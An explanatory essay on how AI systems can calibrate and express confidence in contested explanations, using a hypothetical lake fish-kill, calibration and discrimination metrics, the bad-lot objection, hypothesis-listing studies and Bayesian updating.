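# How AI systems should express confidence in contested explanations

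## What a contested explanation is and when confidence in one is right

A contested explanation is an account of why something happened or is so that informed people or the public still dispute. Examples include explanations of the 2008 financial crisis and of the fall of the Bronze Age kingdoms around the eastern Mediterranean. People now ask AI systems for such explanations, and they take from the answer both what the cause was and how sure they can be of it. A system can identify the cause correctly and still express the wrong degree of confidence.

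Companies that build AI systems already aim for them to express their confidence accurately. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its AI model Claude to behave, includes the aim of avoiding "conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it actually has". OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, revised its counterpart, the Model Spec, in October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the Model Spec's honesty value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. These aims don't specify how much confidence a particular explanation deserves.

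### The lake, and three ways to disagree about it

In a hypothetical case, fish of every species in a lake die overnight during a hot week. Residents blame a factory upstream, and its operator blames algae. A resident asks an AI system whether the factory killed the fish.

Everyone in this story agrees that the fish died, and the resident wants an explanation. An explanation starts from an agreed fact and usually names its cause. Two explanations are rivals when they address the same fact and cannot both be right about its main cause. The factory and the algae are rival explanations in this sense, even if both contributed to the deaths.

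People dispute explanations for different reasons, and the reason changes what a system can honestly answer. Sometimes experts read the same evidence differently. Two freshwater biologists might look at the same water samples and blame different causes, and then the question really is open.

In other cases, experts agree but part of the public does not. Climate scientists hold that human emissions caused most of the warming since the mid-twentieth century, and many voters disagree. The extent of public disagreement is very poor evidence about the climate, though it is evidence about politics, so an AI system that treated it as a sign of weak science would understate what researchers know.

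Other disputes persist even when the parties agree on all the facts. Suppose tests showed that the factory's waste, though within the legal limit, had fed the algae for years, and that the heat then set off a bloom. The manager could still name the heat as the cause, and the residents could still name the factory. They disagree about what responsibility the factory had for the lake, or about whether a long-standing condition counts as a cause, and more water samples would not settle either question. A percentage for "it was the factory" means little here until someone specifies what that claim means.

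Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus". This covers disputes among experts and disputes over values. But the phrase does not specify whose consensus counts, and whether it covers a dispute like the one over climate depends on that.

### Plausible, favoured, accepted

An explanation is plausible when it would account for the facts if true and nothing rules it out. For example, if a colleague is late, their train may have been late. An explanation is favoured when it has better support than every known rival but the question is still open. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone hears that Tim and Harry have just gone jogging together and concludes that they are friends again. An explanation is accepted when people treat the question as closed and only new evidence would reopen it. For example,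 if a dead phone lights up when its owner plugs it in, people accept that the battery was flat.

Philosophers call the step from "this explains the evidence better than its rivals" to "this is true" inference to the best explanation. In science, that step has often taken years. Finnur Dellsén's *Explanatory Consolidation* divides it into stages that line up with the three grades: scientists generate candidates, adopt the best one as a working hypothesis, and only later, if ever, accept it.

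Dellsén's main case is the wave theory of light. Between 1815 and 1818, Augustin Fresnel argued that light is a wave, against Newton's view that it consists of particles. Fresnel's theory implied, surprisingly, that a bright spot should appear in the middle of the shadow of a disc. François Arago showed that it does, and the particle theory had no explanation for it. Even so, the British physicist David Brewster, who admitted that the wave theory was better than the particle theory, would use it "only as a temporary auxiliary". Among other things, the theory could not explain why nitric acid gas absorbs some wavelengths of light and not others. Leading physicists accepted the theory in the late 1820s and early 1830s, and nearly everyone had by the early 1840s.

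The wave theory therefore belonged in the middle grade for a decade or more. An adviser in 1822 would have misled people by calling it either settled or just one theory among several. The middle grade also helps investigators decide what to test next. Dellsén argues in *The Heuristic Conception of Inference to the Best Explanation* that such inference serves mainly to pick out the most probable available hypothesis to work with in further investigation. If the factory is the favoured explanation at the lake, its outfall pipe is the first place to take a sample, and that sample could still show that the factory isn't the cause.

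The public can contest an explanation that experts accept, and experts can disagree about one that is clearly ahead, so "contested" is not a fourth grade. An explanation is "favoured" if it leads its known rivals, but it must pass further tests to be "accepted", as Brewster insisted.

### Confidence as a number

Grades are coarse, and researchers who test AI systems mostly work with probabilities. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) distinguish the frequentist reading of probability, which is how often something happens when an experiment is repeated, from the Bayesian reading, which is a degree of belief. The fish died once, and nobody can rerun that week many times to count how often the factory killed them. "70% likely to be the factory" therefore has to express a degree of belief, equal to one's confidence of drawing a red ball from a bag in which seven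 out of ten balls are red.

The most likely explanation can still be less than 50% likely. If the probability is 40% for the factory, 30% for the algae and 30% for everything else combined, the factory is the leading explanation but probably not the correct one.

We can check stated probabilities by measuring calibration, which is how closely they match how often the claims prove true. If a speaker is well calibrated, about 70 of every 100 claims they make with 70% confidence will be true. If only 50 are true, the speaker was overconfident, and if 90 are, underconfident. A single claim can hardly show either fault, because even a well-calibrated speaker's 70% claims are false about 30% of the time.

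Researchers often reduce calibration to one figure, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, with larger groups counting for more. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) gives the formula:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

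Here Bₘ is one group, |Bₘ| is the number of answers in it and N is the number of answers in all. The share of correct answers in the group is acc, and its average confidence is conf. Suppose a system has given 100 answers at three levels of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
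| 70% | 30 | 21 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | 20 points | 4 points |

The last column adds up to 9 points, which is an expected calibration error of 0.09. A perfect score would be zero. Every gap counts as positive, so overconfidence in one group cannot cancel underconfidence in another. Published tests commonly use ten groups, but the arithmetic is the same.

### Telling true claims from false ones

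Discrimination is the ability to give true claims higher confidence than false ones. The usual measure is AUROC, which *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes as the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

The table has 67 correct answers and 33 incorrect ones. Pairing each correct answer with each incorrect one gives 2,211 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 1,214 of them, and 673 are ties. Counting each tie as half gives a score of 0.70.

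That result is not unusually poor. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, reviewed published discrimination scores on realistic factual questions and found that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85, though some come from models as old as GPT-4. In their simulation, a system that gets a quarter of its answers wrong and has a discrimination score of 0.71 can reduce its errors to 5% by staying silent when it is unsure, but it then withholds 52% of its correct answers. The loss is still about 28% at a score of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at 0.95 or above.

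A system can have calibration without any discrimination. Yona and colleagues imagine one that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers to trust. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) points out that a system can also discriminate perfectly without being calibrated. If it gives 99% confidence to a right answer and 95% to a wrong one, it ranks the two correctly, but anyone who takes the numbers at face value will believe both.

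Real models show both patterns. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) compares the confidence that small image-reading models state with a signal from inside them. For one model, Qwen2-VL, the two looked alike on a calibration plot when the images were clean, but the stated confidence scored 0.49 at separating right answers from wrong ones and the internal signal scored 0.92. The model was nearly always right and stated nearly the same high confidence every time, so its stated confidence looked well calibrated but gave no usable information about which answers were wrong. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in models from several open families, including Qwen3 and Gemma-3. Their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well but had a high calibration error.

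Answering every "why" question with "there are several possible causes and experts disagree" is the verbal equivalent of the constant 60%. Averaged over many questions, that answer may be about as cautious as it should be, but it doesn't help the resident, who would get the same sentence about the lake, the climate and the flat battery. Yona and colleagues object to uniform hedging for this reason. Anthropic treats deliberate vagueness as a breach of honesty when the motive is to avoid controversy or placate someone, and calls it epistemic cowardice. Confidence in an explanation is right when it matches how often claims made at that level of confidence have proved correct and also changes with the evidence for that particular explanation.

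### Why explanations are harder than trivia

Both measures need an answer key, because nobody can calculate calibration error until someone has marked each answer right or wrong. Yona and colleagues sensibly restrict their argument to factual questions with a clear answer, such as which American television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*, and set contested claims aside. The scores above therefore come from easier questions. If nobody sampled the lake before the water cleared, there may never be a key for that dispute. In other disputes the key comes late. Someone marking claims about the nature of light in 1820 would have had to wait about twenty years for physicists to agree. There is no key at all when the parties disagree about what counts as a cause.

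The list of possible explanations is also open-ended. A trivia question at least limits the kind of answer it can have, here a television station, but a fish kill could have a cause that neither the residents nor the factory has thought of. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen warned that the best explanation anyone has may be only the best of a bad lot. Dellsén takes the warning seriously because this has happened. Darwin, for instance, accepted his own theory of heredity, "pangenesis", when he had not yet thought of a better explanation.

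Dellsén adds that when a new theory unexpectedly beats a trusted one, people have reason to doubt the new theory too, because they have just learned that their list of possible theories was incomplete. Fresnel's success had this effect on some of his contemporaries. An AI system that splits all its confidence between the factory and the algae leaves none for a cause that neither side has mentioned.

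Explanations sound true more easily than they should. Suppose a resident asks why fish near a factory are dying overnight in hot weather. One explanation is that poison leaks from the factory after dark and kills the fish it reaches. Another is that algae, thick from the heat, use up the oxygen in the water at night, and the fish suffocate before dawn. Both fit everything the resident has reported, but at most one is the main cause. Fitting the facts justifies only the lowest level of confidence in an explanation, but it can feel like proof when the explanation is well written.

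Language models can easily write such paragraphs whether or not the content is right. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the headline, date and publisher. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer. These results are for models from early 2025. The testers could catch the errors because they had the articles, but a resident who gets an equally confident story about the factory has nothing to check it against.

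## Listing the rival explanations before judging any of them

An AI system can only compare explanations it has thought of. If the factory is the only explanation it lists for the lake, it will choose the factory by default, and nothing in the comparison will show that it left out other explanations.

In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey (2024) describes someone who shares an apartment with two roommates and wakes up to a filthy kitchen. They are on bad terms with one roommate and angrily blame that one without considering the other, although a minute of calm thought would have shown that the other was just as likely to have done it. Their explanation is plausible, but they haven't compared it with any others.

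Davey considers some quick fixes. Requiring the winning explanation to be plausible doesn't help, because the angry explanation is plausible. Requiring it to be clearly better than its rivals doesn't help when the list has no rivals. Requiring a minimum number of candidates, say seven, also fails, since an angry person might think of seven before getting to the one that matters. The fix has to address how people make the list, so listing has to come before judging.

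### The best of a bad lot

Van Fraassen's "bad lot" objection applies to careful people as well as angry ones. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, 1997), which van Fraassen co-wrote, grants for the sake of argument that the best explanation of the evidence is generally true. But people choose only among the explanations they have thought of, so they need a further reason to think the truth is among them before they can conclude that the best one is true.

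If there is a 60% chance that the list contains the right explanation, no explanation on it can be more than 60% likely, however far ahead of the others it is.

Dellsén's *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection* adapts an example from van Fraassen. Someone hears scratching and the patter of little feet in the wall, and their cheese disappears. They think of three explanations: an elaborate prank, a hallucination combined with memory loss, or cheese that has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is almost certainly wrong because they didn't consider mice, a much more likely explanation.

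The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked explanations that later scientists took seriously. He calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. His example in *Darwin's Pangenesis and the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* is the theory of heredity that Darwin published in 1868.

Novick and Scholl's *Presume It Not* describes how pangenesis was supposed to work. Each cell of the body sheds tiny particles, which Darwin called gemmules. These circulate, multiply by dividing, gather in the reproductive cells and pass to the offspring, where they direct its growth. The theory explained why children resemble their parents, why some animals regrow lost limbs and why a trait can disappear for generations and then return. It also explained how offspring inherit characteristics that their parents acquired during life, which Darwin believed they did.

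In this theory, the parent's body produces the features of the child's body through the gemmules. Darwin did not think of the explanation modern genetics gives, that parent and child are alike because both grew from the same hereditary material. That idea could explain the resemblance equally well, but Darwin failed to see it as a serious alternative even when Francis Galton proposed a theory of that kind.

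Stanford thinks today's scientists are as limited as Darwin was in this respect, so their best theories may also have rivals no one has thought of. He expects the problem to be worst where things are too small, too slow or too far away for people to observe. Amoebas are easier to observe than quarks, and dead fish are easier still, so a list of possible causes for the fish deaths in the lake deserves more trust than a list of theories of heredity did in 1868.

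Novick and Scholl agree with Stanford about Darwin but not about other biologists. Darwin called pangenesis a "provisional hypothesis" in print, but in private he was sure it would come back even if his contemporaries rejected it, as most of them did. The critic George Henry Lewes granted that it brought the facts together better than any earlier attempt, but complained that "all its elements are inferences". There was no evidence that gemmules existed, let alone that they could do everything Darwin needed. Lewes had in effect put pangenesis in the middle grade, ahead of its rivals but unproven. His caution limited the harm from leaving an explanation off the list, though it didn't help him find the missing one.

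### Is the objection confused?

Some philosophers, including Jonah Schupbach, think the bad lot objection rests on a mistake. Schupbach argues that any form of reasoning can give bad results if people start with bad material. For example, someone might reason that a shop is shut because it shuts on Tuesdays and today is Tuesday. If today is Wednesday, the conclusion may be false, but the fault lies in the premise rather than the logic. Schupbach regards a list of explanations that omits the true one as bad material of the same kind.

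Dellsén replies that the explanations on the list are not premises. The person with the missing cheese relies on two premises, that the cheese is gone and there were scratching noises, and that a prank is the best of the three explanations considered. Both premises are true, but the conclusion is still very unlikely. In the argument about the shop, by contrast, if the premises are true, the shop must be shut.

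Schupbach could respond that a fair test of the method should assume that the truth is somewhere on the list. Dellsén points out that some terrible reasoning would pass this test. If a source has proposed ten explanations and investigators have refuted nine, then assuming that one of the ten is true means the tenth must be. By this test, people should believe a source that has been wrong every time it was checked. Dellsén seems clearly right, because the test assumes the very point in doubt.

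Peter Lipton suggested comparing an explanation with its own denial, which would avoid the need for a complete list of rivals. But a denial explains nothing, so any explanation would beat it. "No burglar broke in", for example, does not explain the broken lock or the overturned furniture, so "a burglar broke in" would win even if someone else made the mess. The same problem arises when a resident asks an AI system whether the factory killed the fish. "Not the factory" doesn't explain the dead fish, so the system has to replace it with specific causes before it can compare explanations.

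Davey defends inference to the best explanation by making it more demanding. He first requires the winner to be the best of all the explanations that are *easily available*, including those that haven't come to mind. An explanation is easily available if you could get it from a little calm thought, a textbook within reach, or a physicist friend standing nearby. This sets a high standard for a language model, which has trained on many textbooks and can often search the web. It would be careless, for example, for a model to leave low oxygen off a list of possible causes of a summer fish kill.

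Even a careful search may not justify believing the best available explanation. Davey imagines people searching for Bigfoot in a forest whose wildlife nobody knows well. They search by day and by night, in winter and in summer, and leave hidden cameras. They don't find Bigfoot, and the best available explanation is that it isn't there. But they keep making unexpected discoveries in the forest, and might yet find animals that can flee faster than any they know of. Davey thinks they can't justifiably believe the best explanation until they also have reason to expect it to remain the best as inquiry continues. This affects when a search for alternatives can end.

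Shaffer (2021), in *Van Fraassen's Best of a Bad Lot Objection, IBE and Rationality*, rejects the objection outright. According to Davey, Shaffer holds that people are right to accept the best explanation they know of, as long as they keep looking for better ones. Davey replies that this is good advice about what to investigate but doesn't justify belief.

The objection therefore still applies to anyone who concludes that an explanation is true because it is the best on their list. Davey's version avoids the objection only by requiring much more than being the best on the list. Dellsén's alternative, the working hypothesis, requires less. Under either, an AI system can call an explanation favoured after a careful search for rivals.

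### Can language models make the list?

Doctors routinely make a differential diagnosis, a list of the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, and narrow it down as results come in. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested whether 21 language models could do the same.

The researchers used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each model worked through each case in steps, answering questions about the possible diagnoses, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. They ran every case three times, for a total of 16,254 responses, and medical students marked the answers against the manual's key.

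The models usually got the final diagnosis right, but their failure rates on the differential diagnosis often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues infer that models "collapse prematurely onto single answers", while clinicians keep several possibilities open.

The marking doesn't support so strong an inference. A model got credit for a list only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. If a question has ten options and a model has an independent 85% chance of judging each one correctly, it will get all ten right only about 20% of the time, even though it is right about most of the options. A question with only one correct answer gives fewer chances for error, so the marking could explain part of the gap between listing and final diagnosis. A model that listed one disease too many also got the same fail as a model that listed only one disease. For the lake, an extra candidate would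 do little harm at this stage, but a missing one could ruin the answer.

The same paper also reports a smaller gap, from a regression on the accuracy of individual questions. Accuracy on differential diagnosis was 0.21 lower than on final diagnosis, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is still substantial, but it looks much less like a general inability to list possible diagnoses.

Rao and colleagues also limited the models by disabling web search and leaving optional reasoning modes off. Models built for extended reasoning scored 0.76 on a combined measure of all the question types, compared with 0.67 for the others, although listing remained a weak point. No clinicians answered the same questions, so the study can't show whether doctors would have done better under such strict marking. The models included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, which newer systems have since overtaken.

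### Many valid answers, few of them found

A cleaner test needs problems for which researchers know every valid explanation and can count how many a model finds. *HypoSpace* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces three sets of such puzzles.

In one set, the model learns what happens when parts of a network are disturbed. If disturbing C affects only B, for instance, several wiring diagrams may fit, and the model has to propose diagrams that do. In another, it sees a pile of blocks from above and proposes three-dimensional arrangements that would look the same from there, with no block floating in the air. In the third, a simplified version of genetics, it sees which traits the offspring get from some combinations of the parents' traits and proposes logical rules that would produce those results.

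A computer program checks every proposal, and the researchers score the whole batch on three measures:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Validity | The share of proposals that fit the observations |
| Uniqueness | The share of proposals that don't repeat an earlier one |
| Recovery | The share of all valid explanations that the model found |

Usually a model makes as many proposals as there are valid explanations, so a perfect model could find them all. With small sets, the best models nearly did, with GPT-5 and Grok-4 recovering over 99% of the valid wiring diagrams even on the hardest of the original network puzzles. When Chen and colleagues moved to a puzzle with 160 valid diagrams, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 was valid, but the models recovered only 71%, 72% and 58% of the diagrams because they repeated some of them. Checking each proposal on its own would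 not have revealed this problem.

The genetics puzzles were harder. At the most difficult level, GPT-5 recovered 48% of the valid rules, and no model recovered any of the rules with four or five logical operators.

Chen and colleagues explain the repetition by the way a model spreads its probability over possible answers. If it puts nearly all of it on a few favourites, it will keep producing those. When each proposal is an independent draw, the expected recovery is:

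E[recovery] = (1/M) × Σ [1 − (1 − p(h))ᴺ]

M is the number of valid explanations, N is the number of proposals, and p(h) is the chance that any one proposal is explanation h. The term in square brackets is the chance that h is proposed at least once, and the sum runs over all valid explanations.

Suppose there are ten valid explanations and two models that propose only valid ones. The first model has a 48% chance of proposing each of two explanations and a 0.5% chance of proposing each of the other eight. On average, it will find about 2.4 of the ten after ten proposals, and only about 5.2 after a hundred. The second model is equally likely to propose any of the ten, and will find about 6.5 on average in its first ten proposals.

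Asking for more proposals did little to help. Chen and colleagues let three models make three times as many proposals on the hardest genetics puzzles. Recovery rose by 1.8 percentage points for Claude Opus 4, but fell by 1.4 for GPT-4o and 9.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Settings that make a model's output more random didn't reliably help either.

The models also tended to give simple explanations and stopped too early. In one genetics puzzle with 40 valid rules, GPT-4o found nine and then wrote as if it had covered everything. Gemini 2.5 Pro found 23 and Grok-4 found 22, and both gave having listed enough as their reason for stopping. A model's claim that its list is complete is therefore weak evidence of completeness.

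Asking the models for rules of each level of complexity in turn raised recovery for four of the seven, by up to nine points. Grok-4 went from finding none of the complex rules to finding 17% of them. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 found fewer rules overall.

Few people need 160 explanations for the dead fish in the lake, and the best models did very well on puzzles with short lists. They also did well on a small real example. Given viability data for combinations of six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every rule in the researchers' set that fitted the data. Unlike real disputes, the puzzles have fixed rules about what counts as an explanation. But the models' tendency to return to favourite explanations probably carries over to real disputes. If most of what people write about fish kills near factories blames the factory, a model may keep giving that explanation however often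 someone asks.

### Making the list for the lake

The experiments suggest that a system should vary the question between runs instead of repeating it. It can ask in one run what could remove the oxygen from a lake overnight, in another what could poison fish of every species, and in a third what infections could kill them all at once. If each run is kept separate from the others' answers, an early favourite in one can't influence the rest. This resembles asking for rules at each level of complexity, which had mixed results, so it may help some models more than others.

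The system can then ask what each side of the dispute would add. The residents would add a chemical discharge during the night, and the factory's operator would add the algae. Neither has much reason to bring up disease, because it doesn't support their case, so it also makes sense to ask what someone with no stake, such as a fish vet, would add.

A system can list an explanation without endorsing it. In a dispute over climate change, a system that asks both sides for possible causes of recent warming would list the sun, and the evidence can then count against it. An explanation only needs to be plausible to be listed. If something already known rules it out, the system can drop it and say why.

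The system should next merge duplicates and check whether the remaining candidates exclude each other. "A toxic leak" and "a chemical discharge" are the same explanation in different words. If both stay on the list, one explanation can look like two and take up too much of the list. Chen and colleagues' program likewise counts two logical rules as one if they differ only in trivial ways, such as the order of their terms.

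Overlaps are harder to spot. The residents blame the factory and the operator blames the algae, but both could be right if nutrients in the factory's waste fed the algae. The factory and the algae would then be different links in the same chain of causes. The two explanations are rivals only if "the factory" means that poison from the factory killed the fish directly.

A list of culprits will hide this, so the system should list what could have killed the fish and keep the question of who was responsible separate:

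| Candidate | How it would kill the fish | How the factory could be involved |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crash after an algal bloom | The fish suffocate | Its waste fed the algae |
| Chemical spill | The fish are exposed to poison | The poison came from its pipes |
| Disease | An infection spreads through the lake | No obvious way |
| Something unlisted | Unknown | Unknown |

These explanations compete as the main cause, but one could contribute to another. For instance, a spill might weaken fish that then die from lack of oxygen. If the evidence began to point to that combination, it should get its own row. The table also shows why "was it the factory?" has no single answer yet. The factory could be responsible under either of the first two explanations, but the nutrients could instead have come from farmland, or the chemicals from a passing truck.

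The last row is the catch-all, the probability the system reserves for explanations nobody has listed. Without it, the system would assume that the true explanation is on the list, which is the assumption van Fraassen challenged.

A system has to judge the catch-all differently from the other rows. "Something else" doesn't explain why the fish died overnight or why every species suffered, so it will always look weak next to specific explanations. Its share of confidence has to come from what people know about the list itself, such as how well they understand the subject and how often similar lists have missed the real cause. A fish kill in a lake that biologists have studied for years would justify a small share, while Darwin would have needed a large one for heredity. The system should work out the actual number when it weighs the other candidates.

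New evidence can shrink the catch-all even if nobody identifies the explanations in it. Davey borrows an example from the philosopher Deborah Mayo, in which a detective who learns that a killer was under six feet tall can rule out every taller person without listing them. If a sensor at the lake had recorded normal oxygen all night, that would rule out the algal explanation in the first row and every other cause that works by removing oxygen from the water, including those nobody had thought of.

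## Weighing the rivals against one another

Once a system has a list of rival explanations, it has to divide its confidence among them and change the division as evidence comes in. Bayes' rule calculates the new division from two numbers for each explanation. The prior is the explanation's share of confidence before the new evidence, and the likelihood is how probable that evidence would be if the explanation were true.

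### Bayes' rule at the lake

Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, gives the rule for several rivals:

P(Hᵢ | E) = P(E | Hᵢ) × P(Hᵢ) / Σ [P(E | Hⱼ) × P(Hⱼ)]

Hᵢ is one of the explanations, E is the evidence, and the vertical bar means "given". The formula multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total of the products so that the new shares add up to 100%. The explanations must exclude one another and cover every possibility, so the catch-all needs its own row.

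Suppose a system knows only that many fish have died in a lake near a factory during a hot week. It sets the priors below, then learns that fish of every species died in a single night. The numbers are hypothetical.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood | Product | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen crash after an algal bloom | 0.50 | 0.6 | 0.300 | 65% |
| Chemical spill | 0.20 | 0.6 | 0.120 | 26% |
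| Disease | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.015 | 3% |
| Something unlisted | 0.15 | 0.2 | 0.030 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.465, and 0.300 divided by 0.465 is about 65%. Disease loses most of its share because an infection would rarely kill every species overnight. The oxygen crash and the spill both gain, but the evidence is equally likely under either, so the crash remains two and a half times as probable as the spill.

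Without the catch-all, the crash would have come out four points higher, at 69%.

Now someone finds a sensor reading from dawn that shows very low oxygen. The new shares become the priors for the next round. If the likelihoods of such a reading are 0.9 for the crash, 0.2 for the spill, 0.1 for disease and 0.2 for something unlisted, the shares become about 90%, 8%, 0.5% and 2%. (Whether 90% is enough to treat the question as closed is a separate matter.)

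These second likelihoods are easy to get wrong because they have to take the first piece of evidence as given. Dead fish rot, and rotting uses up oxygen, so a lake full of poisoned fish could also have low oxygen by dawn. A system that considered only how often spills lower the oxygen in a lake of living fish would underrate the spill as an explanation.

The next table shows how far the final shares move when some of the inputs change.

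| Change to the inputs | Oxygen crash | Spill | Disease | Unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 8% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Swap the priors of the crash and the spill | 62% | 34% | 1% | 3% |
| Raise the likelihood of low oxygen after a spill to 0.6 | 77% | 21% | 0.4% | 2% |
| Raise both likelihoods for unlisted causes to 0.6 | 77% | 7% | 0.4% | 15% |

The crash remains the most likely explanation after any one of these changes, but if all three are made together, the spill leads by 52% to 31%. A system that has guessed its inputs should therefore try several sets of them, because a figure like 90% means little when it rests on a single set of guesses.

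The resident asked about the factory, and that question also can't be answered from these shares alone. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the factory's waste fed the bloom, if there was one, and a 75% chance that any spill came from its pipes. The chance that the factory was involved is then about 0.90 × 0.50 + 0.08 × 0.75, or 51%. The system would be fairly sure that a bloom killed the fish but almost evenly split on whether the factory was involved.

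### The loveliest explanation and the likeliest

People usually ask which explanation makes the most sense of what happened, rather than doing sums like these. Philosophers have tried to work out when asking that is a good way to find the truth.

Gilbert Harman named inference to the best explanation in 1965. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) uses theories of burning to show why Harman insisted on comparing rivals. Antoine Lavoisier's theory that burning things combine with oxygen explains why a flame goes out in a vacuum. The theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air also explains this, because a vacuum has no air to receive the phlogiston. Harman suggested asking which hypothesis is simpler, more plausible, and less ad hoc, meaning less obviously patched to fit awkward evidence, and which explains more. He admitted that it was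 hard to say exactly what these standards amount to and did not pursue the problem further.

Peter Lipton distinguished two senses of the "best" explanation. The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true, and the loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. "Infer the likeliest explanation" would be useless advice, because people want to know how to tell which one is likeliest. Lipton argued that loveliness is a guide to likeliness.

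In *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, Elliott describes several cases where the understanding an explanation would provide is a poor guide to its truth. In one, the illusionist Uri Geller, who claimed paranormal powers, went on the *Tonight Show* in 1973 after a sceptical magician had told the host how to prepare the props. Geller's powers failed to appear, and he said he was having an off night. If he really had powers and was having an off night, we would understand the failure just as well as if he had no powers at all. But the excuse is far less believable because it is so convenient. Elliott concludes that Harman's standards are decent guides to the truth but have little to do with how much understanding an explanation would give.

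That seems right about Geller, but another of Elliott's cases is less convincing. A friend who was supposed to bring some fizzy water arrives without it. Either the shop had run out and the friend had brought a wallet, or the shop had run out and the friend had also forgotten the wallet. Elliott stipulates that the two explanations are equally plausible beforehand, but says we should be more confident in the first because it is simpler. Yet both make it equally certain that the friend would arrive without the water, so under Bayes' rule they must remain equally probable. Anyone who ends up preferring the simpler one either gave it a higher prior after all or is giving it extra confidence for its simplicity afterwards.

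### Is extra credit irrational?

Van Fraassen argued that extra credit of this kind is incoherent. Pettigrew illustrates the dispute with an urn that holds three balls, either two violet and one green or one violet and two green, with both equally likely at first. If someone draws a violet ball, the probability that the urn is mostly violet rises to two thirds under Bayes' rule.

A fan of explanation might want to go higher, since a mostly violet urn explains a violet ball better. The philosopher Igor Douven has studied a rule that does this by adding a fixed bonus to the best explanation's product before dividing. With a bonus of one sixth, the sum is:

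(1/3 + 1/6) / (1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6) = 3/4

Van Fraassen's objection draws on a result by the philosopher David Lewis. Anyone who plans to update by a rule other than Bayes' can face a set of bets that each look fair to them but together guarantee a loss.

Suppose a ticket pays £120 if the urn is mostly violet. Before the draw, a gambler who follows the bonus rule agrees to sell one for £80 if the ball is violet; if it is green, the sale is cancelled. The price looks fair because £80 is two thirds of £120. The gambler also bets £5 at even odds that the ball will be violet. If it is, the bonus raises the gambler's confidence that the urn is mostly violet to 75%, so £90 looks like a fair price and the gambler buys the ticket back. The gambler loses £10 on the ticket and wins £5 on the colour. If the ball is green, the gambler loses the £5 bet, so the gambler ends up £5 poorer either way.

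Douven (1998), in *Inference to the Best Explanation is Coherent*, replied that one can infer to the best explanation "free of charge". As Pettigrew describes it, this means starting from different priors, chosen so that ordinary Bayesian updating gives the same 75%. Pettigrew answers that such priors would misdescribe the urn. If the gambler still thinks both colours equally likely overall, the priors would have to put the chance of drawing violet from the mostly violet urn at three quarters, but two of its three balls are violet, so the chance is two thirds.

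Douven has also argued that the bonus might be worthwhile despite this drawback, since few people will ever meet that exact set of bets. In his simulations, each with 500 draws from an urn of ten balls, the bonus rule tended to reach 90% confidence in the true contents sooner than Bayes' rule did. Pettigrew points out that a much worse rule would come out fastest by the same measure. It would ignore the first nine draws, then after the tenth become permanently certain that the urn matches the sample exactly. That rule is early when it is right, but it is often wrong.

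Pettigrew adds a theorem by Peter Brown. It shows that someone who must choose a rule now, and will later make decisions with the probabilities it produces, should expect Bayes' rule to serve them at least as well as any other. This is a better argument than the one about bets because it covers ordinary decisions, such as whether to close the lake to swimmers. By this argument, a system whose users will act on its numbers shouldn't add a bonus.

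According to Dellsén, most philosophers in this debate reject the bonus but still look for a place for explanation inside Bayes' rule. On one approach, simplicity helps to set the prior, and explanatory power (how strongly the explanation would lead us to expect the evidence) helps to set the likelihood. The difficulty is justifying higher priors for simple explanations.

Marc Lange argues that simpler explanations should get a higher prior when similar cases have had simple explanations. If the gadgets in a house have nearly always failed because of one faulty part, then one faulty part is a good first guess when the remote control stops working. Similarly, if most recorded fish kills had a single cause, a system could give single causes a higher prior at the lake. But if the crash already has a prior of 0.50 partly because it is a simple and familiar explanation, the system should not raise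 that prior again for simplicity.

### Ranking without percentages

Even without a bonus, someone has to supply the priors and likelihoods. Dellsén thinks people can use explanatory quality to compare explanations, but usually can't use it to work out how probable any one of them is.

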